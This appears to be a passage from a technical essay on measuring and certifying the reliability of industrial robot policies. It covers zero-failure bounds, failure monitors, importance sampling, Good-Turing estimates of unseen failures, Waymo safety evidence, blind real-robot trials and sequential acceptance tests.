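A monitor that caught ten out of ten failures could still miss up to 26 percent of failures on the real robot, by the zero-failure bound. One false alarm in ten successful runs is also far too many for a robot that rarely fails. If a policy failed 1 percent of the time and Sentinel caught every failure, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

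Guaranteeing a lower false-alarm rate takes more successful runs. If the threshold is the highest score among M successful runs, the chance that the next successful run exceeds it is at most 1 in M + 1, provided conditions stay the same. Ten runs, the number Agia used for the chair, can guarantee a rate of at most about 9 percent, while guaranteeing 0.1 percent would take 999. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and Agia notes that a similar one for catching failures would also require data from failed runs. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, so an alarm may come after the damage.

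### How good the check has to be

The planning software for Amazon's Vulcan Stow robot weighs the chance that a tight fit will work against the time a failure would waste. It allows some risky attempts because the robot can usually keep hold of the item if they fail. In a test, a learned version of this calculation raised output from 308 to 326 items an hour. Hudson and colleagues expect about 3 percent of attempts to be unproductive even in mature versions. For failures of this kind, the number of items stowed per hour matters more than the success rate per attempt.

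A robot that fails on 10 percent of attempts would let through about 150 errors per million picks if a check caught 99.9 percent of failures and retries failed half the time, compared with 1,000 for a robot that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time but has no check.

But the first robot needs an extremely reliable check, and Vulcan Stow's check caught only about two-thirds of failures in time. If it had caught 99 percent, the 4,830 defects would have fallen to about 140. Halving failures without improving detection would have left about 2,400. Hudson and colleagues similarly conclude that further expansion will require a "disproportionate focus on reducing defects".

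A check may also fail for the same reason as the robot. Vulcan Pick sometimes took the wrong item when a compartment held two nearly identical packages, such as black and white earbuds. If the same camera and software then checked the item, they would probably repeat the mistake. A barcode scan or a scale is a better check because it relies on different information.

Proving that a check is good enough is as hard as proving that a robot is. To show with 95 percent confidence that a check catches at least 99.9 percent of failures, testers need about 3,000 failures, all caught. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time would need about 300,000 attempts to produce that many. Directly showing a failure rate of 10 ppm takes the same number of attempts, all without a failure. Testers could save time by causing failures on purpose, but this would test the check only on failures that someone had thought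 of.

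## Searching for rare failures before deployment

Causing failures on purpose takes a long time with a real robot, but a simulator can run thousands of trials an hour. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes how to use those trials to find the conditions in which a robot starts to fail.

### Mapping where a robot fails

In Kim's simulated task, an arm controlled by a conventional scripted program has 15 seconds to pick up an object and set it down within 3 centimetres of a target without hitting anything else. Eight conditions vary: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, position and centre-of-mass offset, the number of obstacles, and the calibration error in the arm's joints. An error of 0.01 radians in the base joint shifts the gripper about 5 millimetres at a reach of half a metre.

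Testing ten values of each condition in every combination would take 100 million trials. Kim used 30,000, in two stages:

1. **Broad sampling.** A Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper and a UR5e arm with a suction gripper each had 10,000 trials spread evenly over their ranges. Kim used Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each range into as many slices as there are trials and uses every slice once.
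2. **Concentration near the boundary.** Kim split each range into ten bins and kept those in which the Franka succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. The Franka then had another 10,000 trials inside the remaining ranges, with 30 percent of them on heavy, slippery objects, where success fell most steeply.

The campaign took less than 14 hours on one workstation. For each condition, Kim then estimated the value at which the Franka's success rate crosses 50 percent.

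| Condition | 50 percent threshold | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Mass | 0.42 kg | 0.10 to 0.75 kg |
| Object size | 4.5 cm | 2.7 to 5.8 cm |
| Joint error | 0.010 radians | 0.0004 to 0.020 radians |

Only the friction threshold is precise. The others are vague partly because each depends on the remaining conditions, so Kim also fitted a joint boundary for friction and mass. For an object of m kilograms, the friction at which half the attempts succeed is:

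friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1-kilogram object, so anyone who wants to use the boundary should refit it from the data.

Kim suggests turning the thresholds into operating rules, such as accepting only objects with friction above 0.49. But a robot working at that threshold would fail on half its attempts. According to the fitted model, even grasps of the lightest object with the highest friction in the tested range would fail about 5 percent of the time, or 54,000 ppm, averaged over the other conditions. To pass ROBOGATE, a policy must reach a 92 percent success rate with no collisions and stay within limits on drops, missed grasps and cycle time. The map is useful for rejecting a gripper or a type of part early. A factory would also need to know where failures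 drop to 10 ppm. Confirming that rate for a single combination of conditions would take 300,000 trials without a failure, or about six days at this simulator's pace.

It's also unclear how much the second stage added. Given one random failure and one random success, a risk model trained on both stages identified the failure 78 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a model trained on the first stage alone. But Kim reports the same 75.4 percent for 10,000 and for 20,000 evenly spread trials, so the comparison at an equal number of trials may not be a real one.

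### Scripted control and learned policies

Kim also ran 68 fixed scenarios, including 20 ordinary ones and others with poor lighting, clutter, or transparent or heavy objects. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68, while seven VLAs, including π0, OpenVLA, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, succeeded in none. GR00T N1.6 had scored 97.65 percent on LIBERO's Spatial suite after further training on that suite. Its drop to zero was larger than the drop most policies showed on the modified versions of LIBERO.

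The 68 scenarios are much easier on average than an even spread over the eight ranges, so the scripted controller's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Scripted control of the same kind of arm succeeded in only 33.3 percent of the 10,000 broad trials.

Kim attributes the zeros to differences between the two simulators in rendering, physics and objects, and argues that the test setup must be sound because the scripted controller passed. But the VLAs need a camera feed and a conversion of their outputs into arm movements, and a scripted controller probably needs neither. A mismatch in either could make every VLA fail, even in the ordinary scenarios. Kim suspects such a mismatch in one model, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of its 68 attempts. None of the policies had trained on ROBOGATE's scenes, so their zeros, like those on LIBERO-Industry, are weak evidence about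 how they would do after training on them.

### Testing the hard cases more often

The Franka succeeded in 33.3 percent of ROBOGATE's first-stage trials and 63.9 percent of its second-stage trials, but both figures depend on where Kim chose to sample. A tester has to correct for that choice to forecast the robot's success rate in a factory.

Importance sampling is the standard correction. The tester deliberately runs too many hard cases and then counts each failure for less than one, in proportion to how much the test exaggerated its conditions. If p(x) is the probability of condition x on the line and q(x) is its probability in the test, a failure under x has the weight p(x)/q(x), and for n trials:

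estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / n

Suppose one carton in 1,000 arrives with a bent flap, and the robot fails on one bent carton in ten. Bent flaps then cause 100 failures per million cartons. Measuring that rate to within about 20 percent would take about a million ordinary trials, or 2.4 years at 76 seconds each. Instead, the tester bends the flaps on half the cartons and runs 2,000 trials, which takes 42 hours. Of the 1,000 bent cartons, about 100 fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002:

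100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001, or 100 ppm

The test gives the same answer with about the same precision from one five-hundredth of the trials.

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed to measure failures from known hard cases, such as bent flaps, but not rare failures in ordinary conditions. Even if the robot succeeded on all 1,000 flat cartons in the test, its failure rate on flat cartons could still be as high as 3,000 ppm. If that rate were really 100 ppm, which would double the robot's total failure rate, the test would have about a 90% chance of recording no flat-carton failures. Otherwise it would probably record one, with a weight of almost 2, which would raise the estimated total to about 1,100 ppm.

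### When the frequencies are wrong

The estimate is accurate only if p(x) matches the conditions in the factory. If a new supplier's cartons arrive bent one time in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the true failure rate is 500 ppm, but the test still gives 100 ppm. Running ten times as many trials would narrow the uncertainty range without correcting this error.

Measuring p(x) requires observing the line. Seeing about 100 bent cartons means observing 100,000 cartons, which takes 264 shifts at a takt of 76 seconds. A camera can do the counting before the factory buys a robot, and counting on several lines at once reduces the number of shifts needed. If the frequency of bent cartons later changes, the factory can use the measured 10 percent failure rate on them to recalculate the total failure rate without a new test.

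A second danger is uneven weights. If the test rarely includes a condition that is common on the line, a single failure there can dominate the result. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits this by choosing some trials without regard to risk. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, known as a defensive mixture. If a tenth of the trials follow the line's mix of conditions, no weight can exceed ten.

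A small model trained by He and colleagues predicts which scenes will make a robot fail. They use it to choose scenes for training and, in some experiments, for testing. Their simulated four-legged robot failed at a rate of 3.58 in 10,000, so ordinary sampling would have produced about one failure in 2,800 rollouts. On a real arm picking up a banana, they estimated from 50 weighted trials that their method had cut the failure rate from 11.15 to 3.72 percent. But the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 ordinary ones. At those failure rates, 12 trials would produce an average of about one failure before the improvement and half a failure after it. He and colleagues call the estimates imprecise.

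Testers also have to find the hard cases before they can oversample them. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the common approach of fitting a fast approximate model to past simulations and sampling where it predicts failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions. For example, a search that has found bent flaps may keep sampling them and miss the combination of glare and shrink-wrap that causes as many failures. The estimated failure probability would then look precise but be too low.

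### Counting the failures nobody has seen

When a robot can fail in many rare ways, tests are likely to miss most of them. If a robot has 1,000 possible kinds of failure, and each happens once in 10 million attempts, its total failure rate is 100 ppm. A test of 300,000 attempts would show about 30 failures, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing all 30 perfectly would lower the failure rate only to 97 ppm.

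A statistical method from the Second World War can estimate how much of the tail a test has missed. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure is:

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

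Suppose a packing robot fails 70 times in 10,000 trials.

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Part slips from the gripper | 38 |
| Carton flap catches on a finger | 15 |
| Two parts picked at once | 7 |
| Label covers the pick point | 4 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

Six kinds of failure appeared once in the 10,000 trials, so the estimated chance that the next trial shows a new kind is 6/10,000, or 600 ppm. The formula works because a trial held back at random would show a kind of failure missing from the other 9,999 only if it were one of those six.

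The robot's observed failure rate is 7,000 ppm. If engineers eliminated all ten known kinds of failure without creating any others, about 600 ppm would remain, which is sixty times a target of 10 ppm. That estimate is based on a count of only six, so the true figure could be roughly 200 to 1,300 ppm.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds. If they treated every failure as unique, all 70 would be one-offs and the estimate would be 7,000 ppm. If they put all 70 under "robot failed", it would be zero. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if none of the fixes already in place would deal with it.

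Li and colleagues also address when to stop testing. If a team recalculates the estimate every evening and stops at the first good result, that result will tend to be partly luck. Their method gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it, as long as the system doesn't change. On records of AI coding agents, the bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. They extend the method to tests that oversample some tasks, so a team could combine it with importance sampling.

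*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to operating conditions, and counts those with too few examples as well as those with none. A factory could use the simple version before it has a robot. If 40 carton types appear only once among 10,000 cartons, about 0.4 percent of future cartons will be of a type that was not among those 10,000.

### How self-driving developers faced the same problem

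Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade earlier. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

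Waymo's cars have since driven almost that distance, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company still doesn't compare deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

Waymo relies instead on less severe, more common events. By the RAND formula, about 4 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that a car matches the human rate. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where people would have had 58. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction is probably at least 85 percent. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent fewer. Federal rules require companies to report these crashes, so outsiders can check the counts, which they cannot do for AGIBOT's tablet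 line. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Estimating deaths from injuries assumes that a robot's minor and major crashes occur in roughly the same ratio as human drivers' do. A factory that used fumbled grasps to forecast escapes would need a similar assumption. But retraining could easily halve the fumbles without changing the number of escapes.

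Simulation provides the third kind of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo uses before it approves a release. One is based on crash rates predicted from real collisions and near misses, combined with simulations of what would otherwise have happened. Another is based on how quickly testers are still discovering new dangerous scenarios, which is similar to the Good-Turing estimate. Favarò and colleagues write that no single method covers everything, and they publish no numerical targets.

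The mileage argument has weaknesses that also apply to robots. Koopman points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools miles across software releases because each release alone would have too few. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Factories have an advantage here because each robot works at one station that engineers can measure and control.

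### What the simulator gets wrong

Simulators approximate contact and friction, and different simulators do so differently. Small errors in these approximations matter far more when estimating a failure rate of 10 ppm than one of 50 percent. Suppose a part slips whenever its friction coefficient falls below 0.30, and the simulator draws the coefficient from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The limit is five standard deviations below the mean, so the simulated robot drops about 0.3 parts per million. If the real mean is 0.45, the limit is only 3.75 standard deviations away and the robot drops about 88 parts per million. A 10 percent error in mean friction therefore changes the failure rate about 300-fold. Importance sampling would reduce the number of simulations needed but would not correct this error.

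Some simulated failure rates are zero because the simulator cannot produce the failure. Kim tested three simulated arms with suction grippers, 10,000 times each, and none dropped an object. The simulator locks a suction gripper rigidly onto whatever it touches, so a drop was impossible. Real suction cups lose their seal, as those on Amazon's Vulcan Pick did. The 30,000 trials therefore don't support the 100 ppm limit on the drop rate that the zero-failure bound would otherwise give.

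Sampling each condition independently also creates objects that can't exist. ROBOGATE's ranges allow a 2-centimetre cube that weighs 2 kilograms, about eleven times as dense as the densest metal. Failures on such objects would drop out of an importance-sampled estimate, because their p(x) is zero, but they still influence the thresholds and the fitted boundary. Kim acknowledges that mass and size are correlated in real parts, and that nobody has yet checked the boundaries on a physical robot. A planned campaign of 500 real trials could test the 50 percent boundary, but testing a claim of 10 ppm with that many trials would require a very accurate simulator as well as methods that combine simulated and real trials.

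A search also covers only the conditions that someone chose to vary. The UR5e's trials left out friction, size, shape and balance, which is one reason it succeeded 74.3 percent of the time and the Franka only 33.3 percent. Similarly, a Good-Turing estimate from simulated trials covers only the kinds of failure that the simulator can produce. No combination of ROBOGATE's eight conditions would have produced the lost data connection that left two tablets stacked on AGIBOT's line.

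## Evaluations meant to predict deployment

Trials on real equipment can expose problems that a simulator cannot produce, but they are slow, so researchers try to learn more from each one. Toyota Research Institute controlled its trials tightly enough to compare policies fairly. Tommoro Robotics let conditions drift for an hour at a time and counted how often the robot needed help.

### Toyota's blind trials

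In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot learns a task better if its policy has already been trained on many others. They trained what they call large behavior models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on one task at a time, and compared them with policies trained on that task from scratch. They ran 1,800 rollouts on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, on tasks that ranged from moving a kiwi to coring and slicing an apple.

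A tester who knows which policy is running may unintentionally give it an easier start, and the light may change between the first policy's trials and the last one's. The team therefore grouped its real trials into bundles, each with one starting scene and one rollout per policy, run in random order. The operator did not know which policy was in control. Before each rollout, a screen showed the live camera image over an image of the intended scene, and the operator moved the objects until the two matched.

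The operators scored each rollout by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, including some from earlier rounds, and found a 2.3 percent discrepancy in the success scores. That discrepancy is small for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it is more than twice the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time.

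Each policy had 50 real rollouts per task and condition. Barreiros and colleagues calculate that the 95 percent interval around a success rate from 50 rollouts is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, 50 rollouts per policy can reliably distinguish a 50 percent success rate from one of about 77 percent. The 200 rollouts per task in simulation can distinguish 50 percent from about 64 percent.

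Most differences on single tasks were too small to detect. Barreiros and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policy on three of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data. When they changed the lighting, cameras and textures, it was significantly better on ten. The advantage was clear in both conditions when they pooled the tasks. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they run too few trials.

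The study can rank policies, but it was not designed to forecast their reliability in use. The team made the tasks hard to aim for success rates near 50 percent, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The intervals also describe only one trained copy of each policy. Training again on the same data would produce a slightly different policy, and the study did not measure how much the success rate would vary between copies.

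### When the simulator disagrees with the robot

Two of the tasks had 50 real rollouts and about 200 simulated ones for each policy. The table gives the success rates in percent. The last column gives the real result recalculated as if the operator had stopped the robot at the simulator's time limit.

| Task | Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot with the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
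| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | Single-task | 13.5 | 44 | 20 |
| | Pretrained only | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 9 | 82 | 70 |
| Turn a mug the right way up | Single-task | 37.5 | 84 | 46 |
| | Pretrained only | 48.5 | 56 | 28 |
| | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 46.5 | 88 | 50 |

On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned policy did slightly worse than the single-task policy in simulation but succeeded nearly twice as often on the real robot. The simulated robot often sat still at the start, which the real one almost never did, and the researchers have not yet explained why. They had not tried to match the simulator to the hardware exactly, so a closer match might have predicted the real results better.

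The time limit explains most of the gap for the mug. Real operators stopped a rollout only when the robot succeeded, became dangerous or got stuck, so a slow robot could make mistakes and recover. With a time limit, the best policy's success rate fell from 88 to 50 percent. A production line sets a similar limit through its takt time.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator that is wrong in a consistent way can still be useful if the tester measures the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of those scenes on the real robot. Their estimate is:

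estimated real score = (average simulated score over all scenes) + (average of real score minus simulated score, over the scenes tested both ways)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes. The tester repeats 60 of those scenes on the robot, and the policy succeeds in 45 (75 percent), compared with 51 (85 percent) in simulation. The simulator overestimated success on these scenes by 10 points, and subtracting that from 90 percent gives an estimate of 80 percent. This correction, which statisticians call the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias on average, however large it is. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and astronomers have used it to combine a few galaxies that people classified by eye with many that a computer classified.

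The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In pick-and-place tests with 60 paired trials, the method saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 or 0.59. Adding simulated trials helped only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the 60 real ones. When the team dropped the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the method saved no real trials, because the policy did well from the other three and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

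The method helps less with very reliable robots, which leave few failures to predict. If the simulator and the robot agreed in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 4.9 percent of scenes, or 49,000 ppm. The method narrows the uncertainty around a success rate of 80 percent, but showing a failure rate of 10 ppm still takes a very large number of real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to fine manipulation, with simulated scenes that software reconstructs from images of real ones.

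### Habilis-β and an hour of continuous work

Tommoro Robotics plots each policy on what it calls the productivity–reliability plane, with tasks per hour on one axis and mean time between interventions (MTBI) on the other. In the real-world test in *Habilis-β*, a humanoid takes one item from each of two bins and drops both into an open box passing on a conveyor. The bins hold more than 100 jumbled objects, and each pick rearranges those that remain.

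The robot keeps working for an hour, and staff reset the scene only after an intervention. They also shuffle the bins after five interventions in a row, and refill them when they are less than 10 percent full and the robot has failed three times in a row. The test is much closer to production than a series of separate trials, though the refills let the robot avoid some of the hardest picks at the bottom of the bin.

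The simulated version has three tasks, with time limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds. The next scene starts immediately after a success, and a timeout counts as an intervention. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

| Policy | Success rate | Tasks per hour | MTBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary training | 0.5% | 1.2 | 20 seconds |
| π0.5, ordinary training | 47.8% | 121 | 31 seconds |
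| π0.5, trained on play and continuous work | 69.3% | 207 | 50 seconds |
| Habilis-β, normal speed | 76.8% | 251 | 72 seconds |
| Habilis-β, speeded up | 78.5% | 573 | 39 seconds |

The two versions of Habilis-β have similar success rates. The faster one learned from demonstrations that shortened the free movements but kept contact with objects at full detail. It completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the slower one but needed help nearly twice as often, so its mean time between interventions (MTBI) was worse than that of the retrained π0.5, which had a lower success rate.

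A ranking by MTBI can also mislead, because it penalises speed. If every failure leads to one intervention, tasks per hour multiplied by MTBI in hours gives the number of successes per failure, which is the odds of success. The plane therefore shows speed as well as the success rate. If each intervention stopped the robot for a minute, the slower version would complete about 137 tasks an hour and need 27 minutes of an attendant's time. The faster one would complete about 226 and need 36 minutes, which is less help per task.

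MTBI also has a floor set by the time limits. A robot that never moved would time out every 20 seconds on average, which is almost exactly GR00T's score. Habilis-β's 39 seconds is only about twice that.

The real-world test has the same structure but much less data. Habilis-β had 26 interventions in its hour and the retrained π0.5 had 38, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in output, 124 tasks against 79, is much clearer. Training π0.5 on unstructured play and on demonstrations that ran one cycle into the next raised its real-world success rate from 19.6 to 67.5 percent, which supports Tommoro's argument that policies trained on separate, tidy episodes are poorly prepared for continuous work.

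An hour is long enough to measure a robot that fails every two minutes, but not one that needs help once a shift.

### Stopping a test as soon as the evidence allows

A factory deciding whether to accept a robot doesn't have to fix the length of the test in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for this kind of decision during the Second World War. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the tolerable risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a robot. After each cycle, the tester divides the probability of the outcome at the unacceptable rate by its probability at the acceptable rate, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score.

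Suppose 100 ppm is acceptable, 1,000 ppm is not, and the tester allows a 5 percent chance of error each way. The score changes as follows:

clean cycle: ln(0.999 / 0.9999) = −0.0009005

failure: ln(0.001 / 0.0001) = +2.303

The tester accepts the robot when the score falls to ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.944, and rejects it when the score rises to +2.944. Each successful cycle lowers the score by 0.0009005, so a robot that never fails is accepted after 2.944 / 0.0009005, or 3,270 cycles. Each failure raises the score by 2.303, which takes about 2,557 more successful cycles to offset. The table assumes 20 seconds per cycle.

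| Failures | Accept after | Time needed | Reject if the last of these failures comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 cycles | 18 hours | – |
| 1 | about 5,830 | 32 hours | – |
| 2 | about 8,380 | 47 hours | about cycle 1,850 |
| 3 | about 10,940 | 61 hours | about cycle 4,400 |

A robot with a true failure rate of 100 ppm would have about a 72 percent chance of passing in 18 hours without a failure. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need about 6,300 cycles, or 35 hours, and would allow two failures. Because the tester sets the stopping rule before the first cycle, stopping early does not favour the robot the way picking its best run afterwards would.

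Passing does not prove that the failure rate is 100 ppm, because a robot at about 390 ppm would pass roughly half the time. Distinguishing 10 ppm from 100 ppm takes ten times as many cycles, about 7.6 days for a clean run, and distinguishing 1 ppm from 10 ppm takes about 76 days. The test assumes independent cycles and a constant failure rate, like the simpler bound in the first section.

Sequential methods can also compare two policies. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Beyond Binary Success*, give each rollout a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for part of the task. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at 1, and after each pair of rollouts the program multiplies it by:

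1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that acts like the size of a bet, and the program adjusts it using earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop at 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight straight wins by a full point would be enough, since 1.5^8 is about 26.

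On data from more than 4,500 real rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones, this method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than a fixed-length test and up to 50 percent fewer than the best sequential methods for pass-or-fail results. Partial credit helps because it distinguishes a policy that freezes at the start from one that completes nine-tenths of the task, even if neither ever succeeds.

### Evidence cards and site envelopes

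Even a well-designed test is of little use to a buyer who can't see how the tester ran it. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a proposal from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, suggests that robot papers include a deployment-evidence card. The card would list:

- the robot, the site and the length of the test
- the number of trials, and the number and type of human interventions
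- the effort needed for setup and calibration
- response times, including the slowest 1 percent, and energy use
- the safety monitor, the fallback if something goes wrong, and the status of model updates
- the conditions the test excluded

Authors would write "not measured" where they have no data. A company that advertised a 96 percent success rate, as Google DeepMind did for the Mercedes-Benz trial, would have to give the number of attempts beside it or admit to withholding that number. The rule would take almost no effort to follow. However, makers would fill in their own cards, and a card full of "not measured" would comply.

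Ando also proposes defining a site envelope, the full set of conditions in which a robot may work, including floor space, lighting, workflow rules, data links and the limits of what the model can interpret. A hospital delivery robot can be outside its envelope while still inside its map if the lifts are overloaded. A robot should detect when it is outside its envelope and slow down, stop or hand over to a person. By this definition, AGIBOT's tablet robot left its envelope when it lost contact with its test machine.

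Ando would block deployment for failing any minimum standard for safety, security, governance, updates or the site envelope, however often the robot succeeded at its task. The entries would not be averaged into one score. This matches factory practice better than a weighted average, in which a high success rate could make up for a missing emergency stop.

### Making the test resemble the line

A factory can improve a test's forecast most directly by taking the test conditions from its own records, such as how often each part variant arrives and how full the bins are. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* suggests logging failures, near misses and interventions at the site, rebuilding them in simulation and generating rare variations for training and testing. If rare conditions appear more often in the test than on the line, importance sampling can correct the overall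 estimate.

Evaluators can usually run only a limited number of real-world trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses 100 trials per policy. A statistical model uses the results so far to choose the next combination of camera angle, table height and object position. This reveals more about where a policy fails than repeating one scene 100 times.

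Some part batches and shifts should be kept out of the training data and used only in the test. Suppose one batch of cartons in ten is slightly too stiff for the robot. A test of 3,270 cycles on a single batch would miss the problem 90 percent of the time, and a test on ten batches would miss it 35 percent of the time. It takes 29 batches to be 95 percent sure of including a stiff one. Spreading the same 3,270 cycles over 29 batches takes no more robot time, although the factory may have to wait months for that many deliveries. The Toyota study similarly tested some policies, on a smaller scale, on robot stations that had supplied none of the fine-tuning data and with new versions of each object.

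Testers should count failures by severity, with a separate limit for each class. Suppose a factory can accept stoppages at 1,000 ppm but not at 10,000. By Wald's test, about 330 cycles without a stoppage, or less than two hours of running, are enough to accept the robot. For escapes, the defects a robot lets through, the same factory might accept 10 ppm but not 100, and the test would then take about 32,700 clean cycles. A single limit for all failures would either reject robots that stop occasionally but do no harm or accept robots that let too many defects through.

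Recording how well each attempt went, as capability studies do to calculate Cpk, gives more information than recording pass or fail. Across the Toyota study's five complex real tasks, success rates distinguished the fine-tuned model from the single-task policy on only two, while the share of milestones completed distinguished them on four. A test of a packing robot could measure the distance between the bag and the lid, which might shrink for weeks before the first carton failed to close.

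The factory also has to retest after every model update. The Toyota team found a coding error that had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. In a smaller simulated check, correcting the error made little difference under normal conditions but improved performance when conditions changed. In another experiment, removing the motionless frames at the start of the demonstrations made the pretrained model move sooner but perform the wrong task more often. A retest under normal conditions alone could have missed the effect of the first change, and measuring only speed would have made the second look like an improvement.

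### Evidence that test scores predict later performance

The best evidence so far concerns simulators that predict laboratory results. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds simulated copies of real scenes and reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real scores. The correlation for PolaRiS, a rival system, was more than 0.59 lower on the same policies, although PolaRiS does better when researchers first train the policies briefly on its images. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network to generate video of what the robot would see. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched the ranking from RoboArena's real trials, and the agreement improved with the number of trials.

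A high correlation between simulated and real success rates shows that the simulator puts policies in roughly the right order. If three policies scored 10, 20 and 30 percent in simulation and 70, 80 and 90 percent on the robot, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulator would underestimate each policy by 60 points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) limits its conclusions to tabletop tasks on one type of robot and notes that broader claims would need many more robots, tasks and sites.

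There is much less evidence about performance in factories. Ando acknowledges that the proposed measures have not yet been validated as predictors on a large scale. Epoch AI found that developers rarely measure how well a skill carries over to new objects or places, and advises readers not to assume that it does unless a test shows it. Tommoro compared policies under more realistic conditions, but nobody has checked whether results from an hour on its own test station predict performance over months on a customer's line.

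AGIBOT provides one of the few pairs of results from the same factory. Its error-free shift in April 2026 was consistent with the failure rate in the June broadcast, but a robot that failed about ten times as often could also have completed the shift without an error.

Ando describes how to check properly whether a score predicts how much help a robot will need. Researchers would score many robots at the start of their pilots, then count the interventions at each site and adjust for the hours each robot worked. If robots with better scores did not need less help, the score would have failed. A buyer could run a simpler check with one robot. If the test predicted five interventions in the first 100 hours and the robot needed 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

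### The objection of cost

Real trials are expensive, even for a large research institute. When the Toyota team discovered its scaling error, it could not justify the cost of repeating the real-robot experiments, so it ran the smaller check in simulation. Setting up each scene also takes time, especially if the robot cuts or spills something. Ando worries that demanding field evidence would shut out small laboratories, and suggests shared simulation tools for early checks. Such tools can require little computing. RoboWorld replicated the eight-policy comparison in 100 hours on one high-end chip, though it first had to be trained on what real scenes look like.

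Factories have an advantage over laboratories because their test cycles can also make products. If people inspect every unit until the robot passes, the main cost is the inspectors' time and any spoiled parts. An 18-hour test to rule out a failure rate of 1,000 ppm fits into a weekend, so cost is a weak reason to skip it. Cost is a stronger objection for a limit of 100 ppm, because a run without failures takes 7.6 days, and a company that retrained its policy every week would never finish the test.
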